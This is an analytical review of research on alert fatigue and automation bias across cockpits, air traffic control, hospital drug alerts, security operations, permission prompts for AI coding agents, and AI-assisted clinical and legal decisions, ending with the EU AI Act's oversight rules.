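Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested whether false alarms also do harm when people can look at the evidence. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying, while they watched a small display of nearby aircraft. An imperfect detector alerted them to aircraft on a collision course. For one group of 12 pilots, the detector missed conflicts as often as it raised false alarms. For another 12, the researchers lowered the threshold so that there were four false alarms for every miss. With simple yes-or-no alerts, the lower threshold raised alerts per 80 aircraft from 46 to 58 and reduced precision from 78% to 72%.

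The pilots with more false alarms were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Their tracking error was also 11% lower, probably because they had less need to watch the display when no alert sounded. Response times did not differ overall, but more false alarms slowed pilots by about a second when the tracking task was easy, and perhaps also when the alerts had an additional "maybe" level.

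This is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect. With the yes-or-no alerts, pilots in the group with more false alarms responded faster to true alerts, which is another measure of compliance. The improvement in detection is also hard to explain, because Wickens and Colcombe doubt that the second group's slightly better detector could account for such a large difference. Precision was above 70% in both groups, compared with 14% for the truck alerts, and the researchers warn against assuming that false alarms would be as harmless where most alerts are false.

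Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied working air traffic controllers in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, using radar records around 495 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that they missed more true alerts or responded later. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and found no link between false alerts and how often aircraft actually came too close.

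Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic on radar, so they can see many conflicts developing and tell many false alerts from true ones. Rational discounting predicts this for people with good evidence of their own. False alerts could do more damage when a conflict is hard to visualize, because controllers were then more likely to wait for an alert but less likely to comply with it.

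The study compared only five centers, too few to rule out a moderate cry-wolf effect. At least 42% of alerts were true at every center, so the study also doesn't show what happens when nearly all alerts are false.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a broader study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 alerts about aircraft flying too low. The alerts came from 5 en-route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle them near airports.

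| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No response, en-route centers | 62% | 91% |
| No response, terminal facilities | 44% | 61% |
| Share of responses that came before the alert | 67% | 68% |
| Estimated share of unnecessary alerts | 81–87% | 87–97% |

About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself. None of the alerts without a response led to an operational error, the FAA's term for controllers letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because such errors are rare. The percentages imply at least 375 alerts without a response, and zero errors in 375 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.8%.

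Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, while Wickens and colleagues classed only 45% as false. These figures measure different things, because an alert can correctly predict a conflict and still be unnecessary if the controller has already given instructions to avoid it. The estimate of unnecessary alerts seems to combine alerts that drew no response with alerts that came after the controller had responded. For en-route conflict alerts, 62% drew no response and 67% of the rest came after a response, for a total of 87%. This assumes that controllers were right whenever they didn't respond, so the estimate can't be used to test whether they were.

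Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that the many unnecessary alerts may desensitize controllers. That is plausible, but they did not follow individual controllers over time. Their results could be explained just as well by controllers rationally giving less weight to alerts that are often unnecessary.

Far less precise systems are also in use. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) report that experts reviewed all 315 conflict alerts issued by a West African control system over 11 months and classed 313 as false. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said false alerts increased their workload and 38% said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The system averaged about one alert a day, so volume can hardly have been the problem. It would therefore be a good place to study very low precision without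 overload, but a survey can't show whether controllers would still respond to a true alert.

### Drug alerts as a test of overload and desensitization

Hospitals and clinics have the most detailed records of how people respond to alerts. When a physician orders a drug, software may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic, or that the drug interacts with another one. Physicians override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%.

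Researchers often blame desensitization when people ignore alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026), for example, describes alert fatigue as progressive desensitization. In one earlier study, clinicians' response rate to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial did fall over time, from about 50% to about 35% after 36 weeks.

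Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared overload and desensitization as explanations for alert fatigue. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders, for example to vaccinate a patient or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five. Fewer than 1% of drug warnings led to a change. Because that rate could hardly fall further, the results for reminders are more informative.

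If overload was the cause, clinicians with more alerts per visit, sicker patients or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share of alerts. If desensitization was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder less often as they got used to it.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits per year made no difference. This is only weak evidence against an effect of heavy workload, because a clinician with twice as many visits may have worked twice as many days.

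The 30% drop in acceptance may partly reflect a limit on how much a clinician can do in one visit. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit, which is almost the same number. This is consistent with overload, but it also means that an extra reminder mainly takes time from the others, so its value depends on whether it is more important than the one it displaces.

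The effect of repeated reminders is harder to interpret. Clinicians who had overridden the first reminder for a patient overrode 88% of later ones, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. A clinician who knows a patient has refused a vaccine has good reason to override the same reminder at the next visit. Ancker and colleagues couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand, so they treated repeats as a sign that alerts were uninformative. Clinicians' discounting of uninformative alerts could therefore explain this result as well as overload could.

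One result conflicts with a general overload effect. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted reminders more often, almost twice as often for each additional warning. The researchers suggest that these clinicians may have had more patients on many medicines. Such differences between patients can easily affect the results, because the whole analysis compares different clinicians who were not randomly assigned more or fewer alerts.

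The test of desensitization was much smaller, covering six new reminders and 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination. That decline may have happened because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season. But these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have become desensitized to reminders in general long before the new ones appeared. If so, a new reminder would not have produced an early peak. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that people tire of each alert separately, but it can't rule out a general loss of attention.

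Ancker and colleagues also describe an earlier study that supports overload as an explanation. Experts judged which overrides of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin were inappropriate. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is stronger evidence of overload than a high override rate, because it concerns alerts that clinicians should not have ignored.

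### What an override rate measures

Fatigue should show up as failures to respond to useful alerts. An override rate combines those failures with correct decisions to ignore useless alerts, so it can't show how common either is.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged separately whether each alert was useful for that patient and whether the physician who received it had responded appropriately.

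| | Physicians followed the alert | Physicians overrode the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful alerts | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Useless alerts | 8 | 340 | 6 | 354 |

Physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, including 15 of the 28 useful ones. The override rate doesn't show whether they overrode the right alerts, because following all 28 useful alerts and overriding the other 354 would have given almost the same rate, 92.7%. They followed 46% of useful alerts and 2% of useless ones, so they were not dismissing alerts blindly. Probability matching can't explain this pattern, because physicians who matched without looking at the patient would have followed useful and useless alerts equally often. Discounting explains most of the overrides. Fatigue could explain the 15 mistakes, but so could an unclear message or an ordinary misjudgment.

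These numbers are rough. The reviewers often disagreed at first, especially about the physicians' responses, and reached their verdicts through discussion. Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that physicians frequently overrode and left out warnings about drug interactions, so the finding that 7% of alerts were useful doesn't apply to the hospital's alerts as a whole.

Other studies disagree widely about how many overrides are appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, but from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Two studies in intensive care units reported 0% and 82% for interaction alerts. Physicians are unlikely to differ that much, so the people judging the overrides probably applied different standards. Even so, all five studies that examined harm found more adverse drug effects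 after inappropriate overrides.

Even the number of overrides depends on how researchers count them. In an earlier study at the same hospital in Seoul, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) used the software's logs and found that physicians overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. Park and colleagues found that many physicians who seemed to have followed an alert had placed the same order again within 48 hours. Of the 182 alerts in their sample that the logs classed as followed, at least 155 were actually overrides. Recounting explains only part of the difference between 64% and Park and colleagues' 93%, because the hospital had also switched to a different drug database between the two studies, and Park and colleagues selected alerts with high override rates.

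Yoo and colleagues' figures also show why it is hard to attribute overrides to the number of alerts a doctor receives. Over the 18-month study, junior doctors (residents) received about 260 alerts each and overrode 64% of them, while senior doctors (faculty) received about 17 each and overrode 56%. The difference in override rates could come from fatigue, but residents also had less experience and may have treated different patients. Physicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. Discounting would predict this, because ignoring a true alert probably does more harm to a very sick patient, which lowers the break-even risk.

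An override rate can fall even when people respond to alerts exactly as before. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The removal alone could have lowered the rate, without pharmacists becoming more attentive. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts. If the hospital removes 50 of the overridden alerts and pharmacists don't change their behavior, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. To show that attention improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the removal.

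### Alarm floods in control rooms

In a chemical plant, one fault can set off many alerts at once, which engineers call an alarm flood. If a cooling pump stops, for example, temperatures and pressures in several places may pass their limits within minutes. In older control rooms, each alert needed its own light and wiring on a wall panel, so space and cost limited the number of alerts. With digital control systems, engineers could add alerts at almost no cost, and they added many.

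An alarm flood is the clearest case of overload, because operators can fail to respond properly even if every alert is true. A fault triggers alerts for its many consequences, and operators have to find the cause among them. Rational discounting can't explain a failure to respond if the alerts are precise, and desensitization is unlikely if floods are rare. False alarms in normal operation could still make such a failure more likely, because operators who have learned to ignore an alert may also ignore it during a flood.

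In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues had 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. Only the third, a cooling system failure, caused an alarm flood. For 18 minutes, participants had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down. One group of 23 saw every alert, while a second group of 23 had the less important ones filtered out. The other two groups also had on-screen instructions, and one of these had advice from an AI system as well.

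Comparing the first two groups during the third fault is a better way to isolate the effect of the flood of alerts than comparing that fault with the other two. The two groups faced the same problem with different numbers of alerts, whereas the third fault was also harder than the others and affected a different part of the plant. With 23 people in each group, however, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. If half of the unfiltered group succeeded, filtering would have to raise the success rate by about 40 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

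### Security alerts and permission prompts

Almost all the alerts that network security analysts receive about possible attacks are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, to find one real attack.

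Such low precision doesn't by itself justify ignoring the alerts. If a minute of an analyst's time costs $1, checking every alert pays as long as catching an attack is worth more than $10,000. An analyst who ignores alerts may be making a mistake or may have no time left. The survey defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. By that definition, an understaffed team has alert fatigue even if all its analysts are attentive.

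People who supervise AI agents face a similar task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Unlike risk alerts, these prompts don't depend on estimated risk, so they appear for harmless commands too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

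Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't measure fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

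Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognizable as dangerous. Every tester saw one prompt they should have refused, so the result doesn't depend on how many ordinary commands were safe.

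Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become desensitized, but they may also have grown tired, or reasonably come to expect another harmless prompt after seeing 50 of them. People who approve prompts without reading them also get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Placing the dangerous command at a random point in each session would reduce this selection effect if testers who stopped early were still counted, but Anthropic does not say how it chose the point.

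Fatigue from the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts at work. They may also have been less careful than usual because they had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code. Anthropic published these results when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts poorly.

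## Automation bias: following wrong alerts and trusting silence

Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore alerts, but people can also show automation bias, which means trusting a machine's alerts, or its silence, over other available evidence. Too much compliance with alerts leads to commission errors, where a technician acts on a wrong alert, for example by replacing a healthy part. Too much reliance on the software to raise an alert leads to omission errors, where a technician misses a problem because none came, for example by skipping a routine check and overlooking a leak.

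### When trusting the software is a mistake

A sensible decision can turn out just as badly as a biased one:

| | Reasonable response to a usually accurate predictor | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong alert | All the evidence, including the alert, put the risk above the break-even risk | Other evidence put the risk below the break-even risk, but the person ignored it or didn't look |
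| Missing a problem because no alert came | The remaining risk was too low to justify a check | There were signs of trouble, or a check was cheap enough to be worthwhile, but the person relied on the silence |

Suppose an alert means that a truck has an 80% chance of failing, and repairs are worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. A mechanic takes a quick look and finds nothing wrong, which happens with 90% of healthy trucks and 30% of failing ones. This lowers the risk to 57%, so the mechanic should still repair the truck, even though the quick look contradicts the alert. If the mechanic instead runs a full test that finds nothing wrong in 99% of healthy trucks and 2% of failing ones, a clean result lowers the risk to about 7.5%, and repairing the truck anyway would be automation bias.

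Neither a single bad outcome nor a high rate of agreement with the software proves automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, a tool that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. But an 18% risk may be high enough to justify extra precautions, and officials may have good reason to agree with the tool about low-risk prisoners. To demonstrate bias, a researcher has to know what people would have decided without the software, or create a case in which the other evidence clearly shows the right decision.

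### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues, reports an experiment in which students watched several gauges while tracking a target in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. They knew that the computer was usually right and the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

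The commission errors are strong evidence of bias, because no amount of trust in the computer could justify following it over gauges that were always right. The omissions are weaker evidence, because watching the gauges took attention away from tracking, so it was reasonable to leave some of the monitoring to a reliable computer.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots in 1998. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although the pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce it to idle. An engine fire is so dangerous that shutting down the engine may be right even on weak evidence. The pilots' memories are better evidence of bias than the shutdowns, because many recalled other signs of fire that had never appeared.

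In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation of automation bias based on attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever a reliable system is monitoring, so they miss problems it fails to flag. They also follow wrong advice, either because they don't check it or because they look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. Each time the system is right, they have less reason to check the next time. On this account, experts are vulnerable too, and practice alone does not remove the problem.

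People also make these errors when they have only one task, so having several can't be the whole explanation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favorable attitude towards AI.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

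More recent experiments have tested whether professionals notice wrong advice in their own field. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians decided correctly 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% of the time with them.

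This comparison is unusually informative because it includes decisions made without AI, so the 12-point drop measures harm from the wrong predictions. However, the clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain a little of the drop. The result also doesn't mean the AI was harmful overall, because the researchers included many more difficult cases than a hospital would normally see. For example, if each correct prediction raised accuracy by four points, the AI would help on average if fewer than 25% of its predictions were wrong.

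The experiment also tested withholding the AI's wrong predictions. A second group of clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians failed to give needed treatments more often than without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that the model could defer whether or not it predicted the condition. Some may still have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't need treatment, which would be an omission error. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before.

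*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

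If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the physicians' scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did. Not all of the gap is automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice. The gap includes both the harm done by the errors and the help that the other physicians did not get. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two.

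*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

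A simulation with trainee radiologists gives more direct evidence of commission errors, because it recorded their assessment of each image separately from how they decided to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees sometimes put a breast image in the correct diagnostic category even though the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of these cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the correct management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A correct assessment therefore doesn't guarantee a correct decision, and some trainees may have followed the AI to avoid blame for going against it.

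Error rates are much lower in some other experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, inaccurate AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. Overall, the AI improved the experts' performance.

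The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one. Averaging two independent estimates is sensible if they are about equally accurate, even though the average is sometimes worse than the better estimate. An expert who says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has not trusted the AI blindly, even if the right answer was 30%. Some of the 7% may therefore result from a sensible strategy.

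*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9%. The published counts suggest that these are percentages of all trials, including those with correct advice, so the rates for trials with incorrect advice alone would be higher. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

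### A child-protection hotline with faulty scores

Experiments with invented or past cases can't show how people behave when a real child or patient is at risk, and deliberately giving staff wrong advice in real cases would usually be unethical. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave hotline workers wrong risk scores in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how they responded.

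The workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will call about the child again. It shows the highest of these risks for any child in the case as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

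The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the families' records. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were much too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated what the tool should have shown. They analyzed 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out cases that the law required workers to investigate, those already under investigation and those without a score.

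Workers responded to the tool by choosing different cases to investigate, though the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among cases that the correct score would have labeled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers were also less likely to follow wrong scores. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others, so the workers' extra concern seems to have been justified.

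The workers were worse at recognizing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, so they avoided omission errors better than commission errors. Except among the highest scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. A worker who finds a worrying record has a clear reason to act, but not finding one doesn't prove that the child is safe.

The 57% figure is hard to interpret on its own. It is higher than the overall rate of 45%, so the wrong labels may have caused some unnecessary investigations. But many of these cases may have had a correct score just below the cut-off, and some children with lower scores need help. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not observe what workers would have done in the same cases without the label.

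Workers investigated cases that should have been mandatory about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that high scores raised the investigation rate for such cases from 58% to 71%. One possible explanation is that the fault, which turned records into zeros, lowered scores most for families with long histories, whose risk was obvious to anyone who opened the file. Workers might do less well with errors that are harder to see.

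### Why student monitors did worse

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found the opposite pattern. In their online experiment, 184 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national math test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favorite subject, and a prediction from a statistical model or another person, which they could accept or change.

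Participants changed only 60% of the predictions that were at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. Their changes averaged 9.6 points for the large errors and 11.3 points for the smaller ones. These changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average final error of 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 in a group that could not change them. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

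The hotline and the experiment involved different kinds of error. At the hotline, a score was wrong because the software had misread records that workers could see. In the experiment, a prediction was wrong when a student had done unusually well or badly for someone with that background. The participants had the same nine facts as the model and no feedback, so they had almost no way to tell which predictions were far off. Their failure to correct the largest errors is therefore weak evidence about whether they trusted the model too much. It does show that letting people override a prediction is of little use if they have no additional evidence.

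Freedom to reject a prediction can't explain the difference between the two studies, because the students could change any prediction, while hotline workers sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. Experience may explain some of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline workers had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. The more experienced radiologists and pathologists also relied less on wrong advice. But experience and access to evidence usually go together, and neither study varied them separately.

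Two other studies suggest that experts with their own evidence can resist misleading outputs. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers read essays and recommendation letters and also saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but being shown with the more favorable score did not noticeably improve an applicant's chance of admission. This rules out strong automation bias in that office, but it doesn't show that officers could recognize bad scores, because they may have paid little attention to any of them.

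In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers could examine the images themselves and evidently deferred no more to software than to colleagues. Final accuracy was still lower when the first reader was the AI (80.8%) than when it was a radiologist (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

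The choice of participants may also explain why laboratory results look worse than some field results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies without bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and three similar studies found bias but with much weaker evidence. Expertise does not guarantee good judgment, though, since the physicians in the wrong-advice experiments were also experts.

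### Accountability, training and judging first

People may check software more carefully if they have to answer for the result. In a flight-simulator experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. In the 1998 study of professional pilots, those who felt personally responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This evidence is weaker, because careful pilots may feel more responsible in the first place. Accountability can backfire if an organization punishes people for overriding the software but not for following it.

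In another of Skitka and colleagues' experiments, training that warned people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a recommendation gives people something to question, while silence doesn't prompt them to check. Working in pairs did not reduce either error.

Letting people experience the software's mistakes may work better than telling them about the risk. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who received faulty advice while training for a simulated control room checked later advice more thoroughly. They still did not check everything they should have, and the experiment had only 24 participants. However, Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it too little afterward. Faults should therefore be about as common in training as they will be at work.

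A third idea is to have people record their own judgment before they see the software's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who judged afterward.

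The advantage mostly disappeared once the group that judged first saw the AI's assessment too. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of people who had seen the assessment from the start. The 9-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −6 to 25 points). Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. In the group that judged first, 10 of 74 did so, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, a compromise between clear testimony and the assessment of a system that had been right twice.

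A second experiment with 260 people included three cases in which the software's assessment was wrong. About 31% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 30% of the others, so a large benefit from judging first is unlikely. The evidence is mixed, however, because Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which judging first helped. Their own participants were also laypeople. Recording a first judgment may still be worthwhile if someone else reviews the cases where person and software disagree, because the reviewer could then see a correct first answer.

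People may also need help deciding which advice to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light amounts to a second opinion, so they may have done better because they had more information rather than because they became less biased. Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial also can't separate the cues' effects.

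### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

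These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, such as university admissions and access to public benefits. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, they are due to apply from August 2, 2028. A tool that only predicts truck breakdowns would probably not count as high-risk.

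Article 14 doesn't set a maximum rate of omission or commission errors, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent them. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI answers critically, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The hotline workers could override the tool, as Article 14 would require, but they could also look up the records behind its scores. Article 14 does not explicitly require that overseers have their own evidence.

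## Why people override accurate predictions

People who can override a predictor can correct its mistakes, but they can also reject correct predictions. An override helps if the person has information the predictor lacks that outweighs the prediction, or a legitimate goal that the prediction leaves out. It does harm if the person weighs the evidence badly or overrides mainly to look skilled. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk prediction in criminal courts and found that judges often override predictions, but they found little evidence on when these overrides help.

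### Bail judges and private information

Bail judges decide whether defendants go free until their trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there gives judges the single aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

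The judges usually decide from a written report before they see the defendant. The report contains a predictor's risk scores, its recommendation to release or detain, and details that the predictor doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and any signs of mental illness. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the predictor recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

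Judges who release more people will usually see more misconduct, even if they assess each defendant well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the predictor at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would follow from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who prefers to release more people than the predictor recommends will still match the benchmark if they rank defendants in the same order of risk, so any gap comes from a difference in ranking.

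The benchmark is hard to calculate because it includes some defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers used the shift schedule, which gives judges who work at similar times a similar mix of defendants. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted the misconduct rate of the people each judge released against that judge's release rate. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released.

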